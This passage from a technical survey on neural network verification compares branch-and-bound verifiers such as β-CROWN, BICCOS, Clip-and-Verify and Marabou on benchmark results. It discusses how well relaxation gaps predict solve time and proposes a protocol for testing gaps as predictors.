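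A verifier that gets tight bounds from a mixed-integer solver can still verify more images on small networks. Zhou and colleagues compared β-CROWN with Venus2, the successor to Venus, with a limit of 200 seconds per image. On an MNIST classifier, β-CROWN verified 71.0% of the images, averaging 3.5 seconds, and Venus2 verified 35.5%, averaging 148 seconds. But on the CIFAR-10 classifier CNN-A-Adv, Venus2 verified 47.5% and β-CROWN only 45.5%, although Venus2 took five times as long on average. Venus2 also verified more images on one of the three other CIFAR-10 classifiers it could handle.

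### Bringing back the hull and groups of neurons

The convex hull of a neuron has exponentially many inequalities, and each has its own multiplier in the dual problem. De Palma and colleagues (2021) keep only a small "active set" of these multipliers. Their solver starts from a looser relaxation and repeatedly adds the multiplier for a violated hull inequality. It runs on a GPU and gives a valid bound whenever it stops.

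This design addresses the objection that the hull takes too long to use inside branch and bound. With a small time budget, the solver behaves much like a looser dual method, and it can run longer where a tighter bound is needed. De Palma and colleagues reported that the design made verification faster.

Comparisons between complete tools do not isolate the effect of the hull, because the tools differ in more than their relaxations. Zhou and colleagues list OVAL, a verifier connected with this work, as having verified 11 properties on the oval22 benchmark in an average of 393 seconds, and β-CROWN as having verified 20 in 29 seconds. The OVAL figures come from the 2021 competition, while Zhou and colleagues ran β-CROWN on their own hardware years later. The result therefore does not show that the hull performs worse inside branch and bound. A fair test would run the same verifier with and without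 the additional hull multipliers.

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* presents MN-BaB, a verifier that adds inequalities linking several neurons, such as a + b ≤ 2 in the two-neuron network of the first section. The next table compares MN-BaB with β-CROWN on four CIFAR-10 classifiers, using figures that Zhou and colleagues collected.

| Classifier | β-CROWN, 200 s limit | MN-BaB, 600 s limit |
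|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% (5.2 s) | 42.5% (68.3 s) |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5% (0.8 s) | 46.0% (37.7 s) |
| CNN-A-Mix | 42.5% (4.8 s) | 35.0% (140.3 s) |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0% (0.8 s) | 49.0% (70.9 s) |

MN-BaB verified fewer images on every classifier despite its longer time limit. Its multi-neuron constraints therefore did not outweigh the tools' other differences, but the figures do not show how MN-BaB would have performed without those constraints.

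### Cuts from a mixed-integer solver

GCP-CROWN extends bound propagation to accept cuts, which can be any linear inequalities on the neurons' inputs, outputs and binary variables. Each cut has a multiplier, as each split does in β-CROWN. A mixed-integer solver (CPLEX in these tests) generates the cuts while the GPU searches the branch-and-bound tree. The verifier uses the solver's general-purpose cuts without solving a linear program at each node.

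Zhou and colleagues developed BICCOS, which generates cuts from the branch-and-bound search. They compared it with β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, using the same software and branching rule for all three. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of instances verified, the average time and the average number of nodes. The BICCOS column is for the basic version, without cuts from CPLEX.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS |
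|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0%, 3.5 s, 3,145 | 70.5%, 7.4 s, 5,469 | 76.5%, 5.6 s, 3,331 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5%, 5.2 s, 63,810 | 48.5%, 4.8 s, 28,559 | 47.5%, 4.9 s, 18,614 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0%, 0.8 s, 1,566 | 54.5%, 3.8 s, 18,271 | 55.0%, 7.0 s, 26,609 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 56.0%, 3.2 s, 20,987 | 58.5%, 8.3 s, 37,662 | 60.0%, 3.2 s, 7,546 |
| oval22 | 66.7%, 23.3 s, 36,299 | 83.3%, 32.1 s, 13,182 | 73.3%, 18.8 s, 10,589 |
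| CIFAR-100 | 59.5%, 15.5 s, 1,886 | 59.5%, 19.3 s, 1,884 | 62.5%, 12.7 s, 1,465 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.5%, 28.9 s, 907 | 67.0%, 31.6 s, 809 | 70.0%, 13.9 s, 903 |

The node counts cover only verified instances that needed branching. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether these are the same instances for every method, and they attribute some of the longer average times to solving additional instances.

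This matters most for CNN-A-Mix-4, where GCP-CROWN's average tree was almost 12 times the size of β-CROWN's. GCP-CROWN also verified another 3.5% of the images, which would be seven images in a test set of 200. The higher average does not show that cuts made any individual tree larger, because the additional images could account for it. For example, if β-CROWN verified 20 images by branching and GCP-CROWN built trees of the same size for those 20, seven more images with about 66,000 nodes each would raise the average from 1,566 to 18,271.

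A lower average is more informative, because newly verified images are probably harder than the rest. On the CIFAR-10 version of CNN-A-Adv, GCP-CROWN verified more images than β-CROWN, with 55% fewer nodes and a slightly shorter time on average. On oval22, it verified 25 properties to β-CROWN's 20, with 64% fewer nodes but a longer average time. GCP-CROWN helped most clearly on properties that β-CROWN could not finish.

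CPLEX did not supply any cuts for CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, the two benchmarks with the largest networks, so GCP-CROWN's relaxation was no tighter than β-CROWN's. GCP-CROWN verified no additional properties, and its average times were about 4 and 3 seconds longer, respectively, than β-CROWN's.

### Cuts from completed branches

When a verifier proves a branch, it has shown that one combination of neuron states contains no counterexample. BICCOS turns that result into a cut. If the bound is positive when neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, for example, any counterexample must have at least one of them active, so

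z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1.

In general, if the completed branch has the neurons in set P active and those in set N inactive, the cut is

Σ_{i in P} zᵢ − Σ_{i in N} zᵢ ≤ |P| − 1.

Unlike the cuts in earlier sections, these cuts remove real network behaviours, but only ones the verifier has already proved safe. The minimum of the remaining relaxation can therefore be higher than the network's true minimum margin. This is harmless for verification, but it makes the root gap unsuitable for measuring how much the cuts help.

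Such a cut has little effect on the tree it came from if it is used unchanged. If the verifier split neuron 1 first, every node on the other side of that split already has z₁ = 1, which satisfies z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping some of the splits that contributed least to the bound and checking whether the proof still works. If making neuron 3 inactive is enough for the proof by itself, the cut becomes z₃ ≥ 1, which fixes neuron 3 as active in every remaining node.

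Branches near the root give shorter cuts because they contain fewer splits, so BICCOS explores the tree level by level. It can also start with several shallow trees that use different splits, since a cut from one tree is valid in all the others.

In the table above, BICCOS improved most clearly on CNN-B-Adv-4, where it verified 60.0% of the images compared with 56.0% for β-CROWN, using 64% fewer nodes and the same average time. It also helped on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which were too large for CPLEX. On oval22, the cuts from CPLEX were more effective, and a version of BICCOS that could use both kinds verified 26 of at most 29 properties.

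The evidence for growing several trees is weaker. Zhou and colleagues credit this step with raising the share of instances verified on the CNN-B-Adv classifier to 54.5%, but in their results, the share was 52.0% without it and 52.5% with it. The automatic version, which can also use cuts from CPLEX, reached 54.5%. On oval22, CIFAR-100 and two of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, growing several trees slightly reduced the number of verified instances.

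Easy instances gain little from these steps. Growing several trees takes about 2 to 10 seconds, and shortening cuts adds another 3 to 20 seconds on hard instances. A property that β-CROWN can prove in one second may therefore take several times as long with them.

Zhou and colleagues also tested BICCOS's cuts without GPU bound propagation. They added the cuts to a single mixed-integer program and compared its solve time with Venus2's, which uses the same kind of solver. The program with the cuts was faster on all four benchmarks. This is good evidence that the cuts themselves are strong, but BICCOS first had to run its own search to find them.

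### Updating bounds as the search proceeds

Clip-and-Verify has two methods for addressing the outdated pre-activation bounds that β-CROWN leaves in place. Both use inequalities that bound propagation has already produced.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box. In the example above, making the first neuron inactive requires 7x₂ ≥ x₁ + 6. Since x₁ is at least −1, x₂ must be at least 5/7. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ can be at most 1. Over this smaller box, s₂ is at most about −2.71, so the second neuron is inactive, and the lower bound on the margin rises from −0.78 to 2, its exact value.

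Complete clipping keeps the inequality itself and uses it to bound each selected neuron separately. In the example, it finds the exact upper limit for s₂, −3. It uses a multiplier in the same way as β-CROWN, but to bound a hidden neuron instead of the margin. With one inequality, sorting a short list of candidate multipliers gives the exact answer. With several, Clip-and-Verify adjusts one multiplier at a time and may not reach the best bound.

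Relaxed clipping is fast because the verifier can reuse its stored linear bounds and evaluate them over the smaller box. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that it takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds to propagate all the bounds again.

The next table covers three benchmarks on which the verifier splits the input box instead of individual neurons. The networks in lsnc control physical systems, those in acasxu advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and those in nn4sys perform tasks in computer systems. The last column is the total time divided by the number of subproblems, which assumes that both totals cover the same instances.

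| Benchmark | Method | Subproblems | Total time | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | no clipping | 142.3 million | 115 s | 0.8 µs |
| | relaxed clipping | 66.4 million | 98 s | 1.5 µs |
| | complete clipping | 5.3 million | 84 s | 15.8 µs |
| acasxu | no clipping | 7.2 million | 281 s | 39 µs |
| | relaxed clipping | 2.6 million | 150 s | 59 µs |
| | complete clipping | 1.5 million | 169 s | 110 µs |
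| nn4sys | no clipping | 4.4 million | 1,581 s | 356 µs |
| | relaxed clipping | 2.3 million | 1,166 s | 507 µs |
| | complete clipping | 2.1 million | 2,846 s | 1,329 µs |

The figures without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, so their times may reflect different hardware. The two clipping methods verified the same number of properties on each benchmark, so their times are easier to compare with each other.

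Moving from relaxed to complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems on all three benchmarks. Consistent with the break-even rule, it saved time only on lsnc, where the number of subproblems fell 12.4-fold and the time per subproblem rose 10.7-fold, so total time fell by 14%. On acasxu, the number fell 1.7-fold but the time per subproblem rose 1.9-fold, so total time rose by 12%. On nn4sys, complete clipping removed only 7% of the subproblems and made each one take 2.6 times as long.

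Complete clipping helped much more on harder control problems. For a simulated quadrotor, the verifier failed to finish within three days without clipping. It finished in 209,504 seconds with relaxed clipping, after 2.6 billion subproblems, and in 78,818 seconds with complete clipping, after 1.1 billion. On a larger version of the problem, it finished only with complete clipping, in about 29 hours.

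Clipping also sped up searches that split neurons. On CNN-A-Adv for CIFAR-10, β-CROWN verified 45.5% of the images with or without clipping, but clipping cut its average time from 5.26 to 1.35 seconds. On CIFAR-100, clipping raised the number of verified properties from 119 to 126 and cut the average time from 8.15 to 6.59 seconds.

Clipping, which narrows pre-activation bounds, can add to the benefit of cuts. Using clipping with BICCOS raised the number of verified properties from 121 to 131 on CIFAR-100 and from 138 to 144 on Tiny ImageNet.

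### Linking a few neurons in Marabou

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, looked for a compromise between relaxing every neuron separately and linking nearly all of them. They changed only the bounds that Marabou computes before branching. Marabou normally computes these bounds with DeepPoly, a form of linear bound propagation, and it still used DeepPoly at later nodes.

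Each round of the method selects two or three neurons in one layer and derives inequalities that link their outputs. To strengthen an inequality, the method computes a separate limit for each combination of the neurons' states, such as active and inactive, and keeps the weakest limit. It then solves linear programs to narrow the bounds throughout the network.

The experiments covered 344 robustness queries on MNIST classifiers, each with a limit of 14,100 seconds. Most of the networks use LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The table gives the number of queries solved, with the mean time on those queries in brackets. The last column is for a version that links nearly all neurons, in small groups.

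| Network | DeepPoly | Few neurons, one round | Few neurons, up to ten rounds | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 97 (129 s) | 100 (49 s) | 100 (67 s) | 40 (5,003 s) |
| LeakyReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 33 (501 s) | 97 (234 s) | 98 (294 s) | 0 |
| LeakyReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 26 (16 s) | 27 (137 s) | 29 (1,321 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 18 (6,742 s) | 18 (5,607 s) | 18 (6,138 s) | 0 |
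| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 10 (46 s) | 29 (57 s) | 29 (54 s) | 36 (6,485 s) |
| LeakyReLU and sigmoid | 18 (19 s) | 27 (28 s) | 27 (22 s) | 18 (50 s) |
| All | 202 (751 s) | 298 (451 s) | 301 (619 s) | 94 (4,622 s) |

One round of tightening raised the number of solved queries from 202 to 298. Up to nine further rounds added only three more solved queries and raised the mean time by 37%. Linking nearly all neurons took too long on most networks, but it solved all 36 queries on the network with bilinear and softmax functions, where the lighter version solved 29.

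The two means cover different sets of queries, so the 37% increase does not measure the slowdown on individual queries. The total time on solved queries rose by about 52,000 seconds, and the three additional queries could account for up to 42,300 seconds of that. If Marabou solved the other 298 queries in both tests, their average slowdown was between about 7% and 39%. Two-thirds of the additional time came from the 14-layer network, where Marabou solved two more queries with the extra rounds. On the last two networks in the table, the mean time fell while the number of solved queries stayed the same.

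Shmuel and Katz found that tightening made dozens of easy queries slower, because DeepPoly's bounds were already good enough. Tightening helped on harder queries, especially for the eight-layer network. When the method picked neurons at random, Marabou solved 273 queries instead of 301.

### Choosing splits by relaxation error

Tightening a neuron reduces its relaxation error and splitting it removes the error completely, so the same scores can guide the choice of neurons for both. Clip-and-Verify uses a score from Bunel and colleagues' branching rule to decide which neurons to tighten, and Shmuel and Katz adapted another branching rule for the same purpose.

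Li and colleagues use relaxation error to choose splits. When the bound at a node is negative, their method finds the input where the linear lower bound is smallest. This needs no linear program, because each input variable takes its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and its upper limit if negative. If the resulting input is not a real counterexample, the negative value there must come from relaxation error at some neurons.

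The method scores each neuron by its error at this input and by how strongly that error can lower the bound, then splits the neuron with the highest score. Liao and colleagues used a similar score, based on a linear program's solution, to choose which ReLUs keep their binary variables.

Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with two neurons that affect the output equally. Neuron A has bounds of −2 and 18, and neuron B has bounds of −4 and 4. At the spurious counterexample, the pre-activation values are 8 for A and 0 for B, so the relaxation errors are 1 and 2. B is therefore the better neuron to split, although a rule based on width would choose A.

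The example is a good argument against using width, but it does not show that the counterexample is necessary, because choosing the largest possible error (1.8 for A and 2 for B) would also select B. The counterexample's location changes the choice if the pre-activation values are instead 0 for A and 3 for B. The errors are then 1.8 and 0.5, so the verifier should split A.

Li and colleagues added this rule to α,β-CROWN and report smaller trees and shorter times on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than with established rules. A relaxation can therefore affect tree size through the choice of splits as well as through its bound. A tighter relaxation may move the spurious counterexample and lead to different splits, so Shah and colleagues' warning about larger trees also applies to these verifiers.

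### Competition results and what they can show

α,β-CROWN, which includes β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, BICCOS and Clip-and-Verify, won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in both 2024 and 2025. Its lead depends on the type of network. On the small acasxu networks, Zhou and colleagues list 138 verified properties for α,β-CROWN, 138 for NeuralSAT, 137 for PyRAT and 134 for Marabou. On CIFAR-100, β-CROWN alone verified 119 properties in their tests, compared with 68 for PyRAT and none for Marabou in the 2024 competition.

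These rankings favour fast bounds on large networks, but they do not isolate the effect of tightness, because the tools also differ in branching rules, hardware use and software quality. They also use different attacks to find counterexamples, and a stronger attack can settle a false property before the relaxation matters. Shmuel and Katz's totals have a similar limitation, because they combine proofs and counterexamples.

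Even the same method's average time can vary widely between experiments. On Tiny ImageNet, β-CROWN averaged 28.88 seconds in the BICCOS experiments and 8.65 seconds in the Clip-and-Verify experiments, although it verified 135 properties in both. In the BICCOS experiments, BICCOS took less than half as long as β-CROWN on this benchmark, but the two visited almost the same number of nodes, so smaller trees cannot explain the difference.

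The number of verified properties can also change. On CNN-B-Adv, BICCOS verified 54.5% of the images in the first set of experiments and 51.0% in the second, possibly because the second did not use cuts from CPLEX. The published average time for MN-BaB on oval22 is 239 seconds in one paper and 137 seconds in the other, although both attribute the result to the 2022 competition and report 19 verified properties.

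Tests that switch one method on or off within the same verifier avoid most of these problems. The best available examples are the comparison of relaxed with complete clipping and the tests of one and ten rounds in Marabou. Neither reports root bounds, so they show how extra tightening affected the search but not how much of the root gap it closed.

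## How well a gap predicts solve time across instances

The experiments so far mostly changed the relaxation or the network and measured the effect on solve time. They don't establish that a gap can predict which problems will take longest for one verifier with one relaxation, though it might. A tighter relaxation could halve the solve time of every image in a benchmark even if the images with the largest gaps were no slower than the rest. Solve time also depends on how much each branch raises the bound, how long each node takes and whether a counterexample exists.

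### Predicting which runs will time out

Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained classifiers to predict early in a run whether it would time out. They recorded runs of α,β-CROWN, OVAL and VeriNet, a verifier that combines bound propagation with a linear programming solver. The runs covered up to 11 benchmarks, with a limit of 600 seconds per instance. They then simulated a rule that checks each run every ten seconds and stops it if the classifier is more than 99% confident that it will time out.

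Each classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It used two kinds of features:

- **Fixed at the start:** the network's margin on the original image, the bounds from the initial incomplete methods, the lowest margin found by an attack, and the number of unstable neurons.
- **Updated during the run:** the number of subproblems, the share already proved, the depth of the tree, the current lower bound and the time taken by the latest batch on the GPU.

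The features therefore include the distance to threshold and, through the attack's margin, an upper limit on the root gap.

On average, the classifiers caught 84% of timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the solvable runs that lasted beyond ten seconds. Running time fell by an average of 64%, with every pair of verifier and benchmark weighted equally. α,β-CROWN's total running time fell by 78%, from 326 to 71 GPU hours, and it lost 17 of its 5,785 solved instances.

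The table shows six of the α,β-CROWN benchmarks. The last column comes from a separate test, in which a random forest predicted the running time itself after ten seconds. That column gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual times, which is 1 if the predictions put the instances in the right order and around 0 if they are no better than chance.

| Benchmark | Solved | Time | Solved with early stopping | Time with early stopping | Rank correlation |
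|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 868 of 960 | 31.4 h | 868 | 22.0 h | 0.95 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 979 of 980 | 1.3 h | 969 | 1.0 h | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, Marabou benchmark | 193 of 500 | 51.7 h | 192 | 2.5 h | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, oval21 | 210 of 500 | 50.5 h | 207 | 7.6 h | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | 361 of 500 | 24.7 h | 360 | 4.9 h | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 421 of 500 | 14.6 h | 421 | 4.5 h | 0.76 |

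The time saved greatly overstates how much the classifiers learned about difficulty. On the Marabou benchmark, timeouts accounted for about 99% of the original running time, so almost any rule for stopping early would have saved most of it. Only 11 to 15 of the solved instances took longer than ten seconds, so with a fixed ten-second limit the verifier would have solved at least 178 instances in less than 1.4 hours. With the classifier's confidence threshold lowered to 50%, the verifier did better, solving 188 in 1.1 hours.

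Predicting the time itself was harder. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that those predictions did not generalise well enough to be useful in practice.

### Starting bounds and progress during the search

Kaulen and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to the predictions and repeated the experiments with one feature removed at a time. For α,β-CROWN, the most useful features were the number of subproblems created, the number already bounded and the current lower bound. The initial bounds mattered mainly at the first few checkpoints.

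The model of tree growth suggests that this is because the root bound gives the distance to the threshold but not the gain per branch. An instance that starts at −5 and gains 1 per branch needs five layers, while one that starts at −2 and gains 0.1 needs 20. After ten seconds of search, the current bound and the number of subproblems together give some indication of the gain.

The number of unstable neurons contributed little to the classifiers' predictions. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that the number limits only the size of the full search tree, which no run came close to exploring within 600 seconds. They also trained a separate classifier for each benchmark, and most benchmarks used a single network, so the number probably varied less than it would across networks.

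Starting bounds were the most influential features on two fully connected MNIST networks, where α,β-CROWN runs a mixed-integer solver for up to the first 240 seconds. Removing the attack's margin in particular made the predictions worse. Running time was also predicted best on these two networks, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. A gap may therefore predict solve time better for a mixed-integer solver than for fast bound propagation, although the networks also differ. Kaulen and colleagues did not report how well the root bound alone predicts time.

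### Instances built to be difficult

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, tested a gap more directly. They constructed 225 instances designed to be robust, most of them with a mathematical proof, and ran five verifiers on them with a limit of 600 seconds. For each instance, they computed five possible predictors of a timeout:

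- the lowest margin in a sample of inputs
- the relative gap between that margin and the bound from interval arithmetic
- the fraction of neurons that are unstable
- the variety of slopes that the margin has across the input region
- the number of input coordinates to which the margin is effectively sensitive

One family of networks isolates the effect of the gap. Its margin is a concave function, so the minimum always lies at a corner of the input box, and the last two predictors stay near zero. Verifiers still slowed down or timed out as the relative gap grew, which is good evidence that a loose relaxation alone can make an instance hard.

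In other results, the fraction of unstable neurons had little effect on the timeout rate when the margin was sensitive to only a few input coordinates. A study of one predictor at a time would miss this interaction.

Different verifiers can also take very different times on instances with the same gap. In another family of instances, the pre-activation values of two neurons always add up to a positive constant, so at least one neuron is active. A relaxation that treats the neurons separately allows both outputs to be zero and gives a bound that is too low. PyRAT solved all 14 instances tested in an average of 21 seconds, while α,β-CROWN solved 13 and averaged 70 seconds, including its timeout. NeuralSAT solved six and Marabou solved two. The interval gap of an instance doesn't depend on the verifier, so it cannot explain these differences.

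### Instances that are hard for one verifier and easy for another

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, found similar differences on networks from the research literature. They ran eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images per network and an hour per run. The table covers the ReLU networks without max-pooling, with pixel changes of up to 0.012 and 2,500 instances per dataset.

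| Verifiers | Dataset | Solved by at least one | Solved by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five on CPUs | MNIST | 1,913 | 42 |
| Five on CPUs | CIFAR-10 | 972 | 0 |
| Three on GPUs | MNIST | 2,308 | 948 |
| Three on GPUs | CIFAR-10 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

Even the best verifiers failed on instances that others solved. On the CIFAR-10 networks, Neurify solved 915 instances and VeriNet 841, but running both for half an hour each solved 963. Neurify must therefore have solved at least 122 instances that VeriNet did not, and VeriNet at least 48 that Neurify did not. The instances in the first group were easier than those in the second for Neurify but harder for VeriNet, so no single ranking by difficulty can be right for both verifiers. A predictor of solve time has to include something about the verifier, such as the bound it computes.

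Some of these differences have causes other than difficulty. On CIFAR-10, most failures of the CPU verifiers came from unsupported network structures or unexplained errors. On MNIST, nnenum often ran out of its 3 GB of memory. With more memory it mostly timed out, so most of those failures did reflect difficulty.

The ranking of verifiers also depended on how much the pixels were allowed to change. On MNIST, Marabou solved far fewer instances than most of the other CPU verifiers when the allowed changes were small, but matched or beat them when the changes were large. A predictor fitted at one size of change may therefore fail at another.

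### True and false properties

A larger distance to threshold should mean more work only when the property is true. When it is false, the verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, and an attack may find one in a fraction of a second, however loose the relaxation is. If the attack fails, the solve time depends on how soon the search reaches a branch where the relaxation's solution is a real counterexample.

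Mixing true and false properties can hide a perfect relationship between distance and solve time. Suppose three true properties have distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 and take 5, 50 and 500 seconds. Three false ones have distances of 3, 4 and 5, and an attack refutes each in 0.1 seconds. The distance can be scored as a predictor by concordance, the share of pairs in which the instance with the larger distance takes longer. A score of 50% is no better than chance. Concordance is 100% among the true properties but only 25% in the combined data (3 of 12 pairs, excluding ties), so a larger distance appears to make instances easier.

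Benchmarks can differ greatly in their mix of true and false properties. Among the instances that at least one GPU verifier solved in the study by König and colleagues, 94% of the MNIST properties were true and 96% of the CIFAR-10 properties were false. All 1,048 CIFAR-10 instances that every GPU verifier solved were false. The MNIST results therefore mostly measure proving, while the CIFAR-10 results mostly measure the search for counterexamples. The accuracy figures of Kaulen and colleagues combine true and false properties.

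Separating them requires reliable labels. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) notes that the correct answer is generally unknown in advance and that verifiers sometimes disagree. Troxell and colleagues found false counterexamples, many caused by numerical tolerances, and a bug that made one verifier certify false properties.

Properties with a minimum margin very close to zero are especially hard to label. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers now check counterexamples by running the submitted input through a fixed reference program. If the input is allowed but its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier that submitted it still gets full points, but the result does not count as evidence against a verifier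 that certified the property. A study of gaps could likewise put these cases in a separate group.

### Timeouts and averages

When a run reaches its time limit, we know only that its solve time exceeds the limit. Researchers handle such runs in several ways, and the choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose methods A and B attempt six instances with a limit of 600 seconds.

| Instance | A | B |
|---|---|---|
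| 1 | 2 s | 10 s |
| 2 | 4 s | 12 s |
| 3 | 6 s | 14 s |
| 4 | timeout | 60 s |
| 5 | timeout | 90 s |
| 6 | timeout | timeout |

B solved five of the six instances and A solved three. If each timeout counts as 600 seconds, A averages 302 seconds and B averages 131. Averaging over only the three instances that both methods solved makes A look three times faster, at 4 seconds to B's 12, because it leaves out the two instances where B's extra work helped.

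Counting timeouts at the limit makes the result depend on the limit. With a limit of 20 seconds, both methods solve three instances, and the averages become 12 seconds for A and 16 for B. With a limit of 600 seconds, the true difference may be larger than it appears, since A might need hours for instances 4 and 5.

Averages over solved instances can also hide an increase in difficulty within a single method. Troxell and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on networks whose neurons compute powers instead of ReLUs. With a 300-second limit, it solved all five instances when the power was 16 but only two when the power was 22. The average time on solved instances rose only from 8.00 to 8.85 seconds, but with timeouts included it rose to 187.51 seconds.

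A verifier can leave an instance unsolved without timing out. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examined verifiers with a limit of 900 seconds. More than half of the inconclusive answers took close to the full time, but almost a third came within the first few seconds, which suggests that the verifiers had rejected the problem. Counting those rejections as timeouts would make unsupported problems look hard. Nearly all the wrong answers also came within seconds, so some problems would look easy if wrong answers were counted as solved.

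Competition times need to be interpreted with particular care. VNN-COMP 2026 gave no bonus for finishing early. The organisers measured each tool's start-up time on tiny networks but used it only to adjust the time limits, so the recorded times still include start-up, which can account for much of the total on easy instances.

### Random variation between runs

A mixed-integer solver can take very different times on the same problem after a change that should not matter, such as a new random seed or a different order of variables. Lodi and Tramontani (2013), in *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming*, trace much of this to ties. Solvers choose cuts and branching variables by score, and when candidates tie, the order of the variables or a rounding error can decide between them. A different choice near the root can change the whole search tree. In one example, the same version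 of CPLEX solved a scheduling problem at the root node on one type of computer and needed 1,426 nodes on another.

Such differences are common. FICO (2018), which makes the Xpress solver, ran each of 240 problems with ten random orderings. The slowest run took more than twice as long as the fastest on 118 problems and more than ten times as long on 30. One problem took 0.02 seconds with one ordering and timed out with another.

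Large test sets average out much of this variation, but solve times on hard problems remain noisy. Lodi and Tramontani compared two seeds of CPLEX on about 3,100 problems. Average times were almost equal overall, but differed by 8% on the 236 problems that took at least 1,000 seconds with one of the seeds. Many comparisons of relaxations for verification use 100 instances or fewer, so a small difference in solve time may be noise.

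Variation also biases comparisons when researchers select hard instances by one method's solve times. Some of those instances took long only because of bad luck, so almost any change to the method will appear to help. Lodi and Tramontani show this by turning off one family of cuts in CPLEX. The table gives the average time without these cuts as a multiple of the time with them.

| Problems included | Selected by either version's time | Selected by the default version's time |
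|---|---|---|
| All | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| At least 100 s | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| At least 1,000 s | 1.23 | 0.82 |

Removing the cuts makes the hardest problems 23% slower under the fair selection, but appears to make them 18% faster under the biased one. Testing a tighter relaxation only on images that were slow with big-M would bias the results in its favour in the same way.

Picking the best of several runs is also misleading. Lodi and Tramontani cite a benchmark in which choosing the fastest of five seeds for each problem cut Gurobi's average time by 31% compared with its default seed. A researcher who tries five relaxations and keeps the fastest for each instance could see a similar improvement even if all five were equally good.

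### Why node counts differ between tools

Node counts avoid differences in hardware, but they are comparable only within one tool because a "node" is a different unit of work in each. Troxell and colleagues classify verifiers by the kind of proof each one constructs. α,β-CROWN divides the problem into parts and bounds each part. NeuralSAT tries partial assignments of neuron states and learns from contradictions, so one step may rule out combinations in many parts of the tree. nnenum pushes sets of possible values through the network and splits them when necessary.

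Node counts can differ even among tools that split problems in the same way, because some tools count subproblems that they have created but not yet bounded. Gurobi may spend minutes on presolve and cuts and then report a single node, while a GPU verifier may process thousands of nodes in a second. Within one tool, the node count still shows whether a slow run had a large tree or nodes that each took a long time to process.

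### A protocol for testing a gap as a predictor

The following procedure tests whether a gap predicts solve time for one verifier.

1. **Choose the instances before timing them.** Include easy and hard cases, and do not select them by one method's solve times. Analyse each network separately, because the scale of the output affects the distance to threshold. Keep the software, hardware and time limit the same throughout.

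2. **Log the starting point.** Record the root bound before presolve and after cuts, the lowest margin found by an attack, the number of unstable neurons and the time spent on tightening. If the verifier uses bound propagation, record the bound that it actually reaches as well as the value of the LP relaxation.

3. **Log the search.** Record the number of nodes, the time spent on them and the lower bound at regular intervals. The gains from the first few splits help to show whether the distance fails as a predictor because the gain per branch varies.

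4. **Record how each run ended.** Distinguish proofs, counterexamples from an attack, counterexamples from branching, timeouts, memory failures and other errors. Check every counterexample in the original network. Try to settle timeouts with a longer run or another verifier. If some remain unsettled, analyse the true properties both with and without them.

5. **Use at least five seeds.** Gurobi recommends repeating the same model with different values of its seed parameter to measure variability. Use the same seeds for every instance, and report the median and the range.

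6. **Keep timeouts in the analysis.** Treat each one as longer than every solved run, and leave out pairs in which both runs timed out. For example, suppose five true properties have distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and the first three take 2, 40 and 15 seconds while the others time out. Nine of the ten pairs are usable, and the distance orders eight of them correctly, so concordance is 89%.

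7. **Compare the gap with simpler predictors.** Fit one model with the number of unstable neurons and the attack's margin, and another that also includes the gap. Test both on instances that neither model has seen. The gap is useful only if it improves the predictions.

The number of seeds matters because noise limits how accurate any predictor can be. Suppose typical solve times differ between instances by a standard deviation of 0.8 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and repeated runs of one instance differ by 0.4, or a factor of about 2.5. Even a perfect predictor of the typical logarithmic time would then have a correlation of only 0.89 with the result of a single run. Averaging the logarithms over five seeds raises this limit to 0.98, and averaging over ten raises it to 0.99. Five seeds are enough here, but noisier instances need more.

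For each predictor, researchers should report the concordance on true properties with a confidence interval, which they can get by repeatedly resampling the instances. The resampling should keep all seeds of an instance together because they are not independent. Researchers should report results for false properties separately, and list those refuted by an attack on their own.

If the study also compares two relaxations, it should report how many instances each one solved, followed by the shifted geometric mean of the times, with timeouts counted at the limit. In the six-instance example, with a shift of one second, this mean is 52 seconds for A and 43 for B, while the ordinary averages are 302 and 131. Timeouts affect the shifted geometric mean less than the ordinary average, but it still depends on the limit. A plot of the number of instances solved against time shows which method has solved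 more instances at each time.
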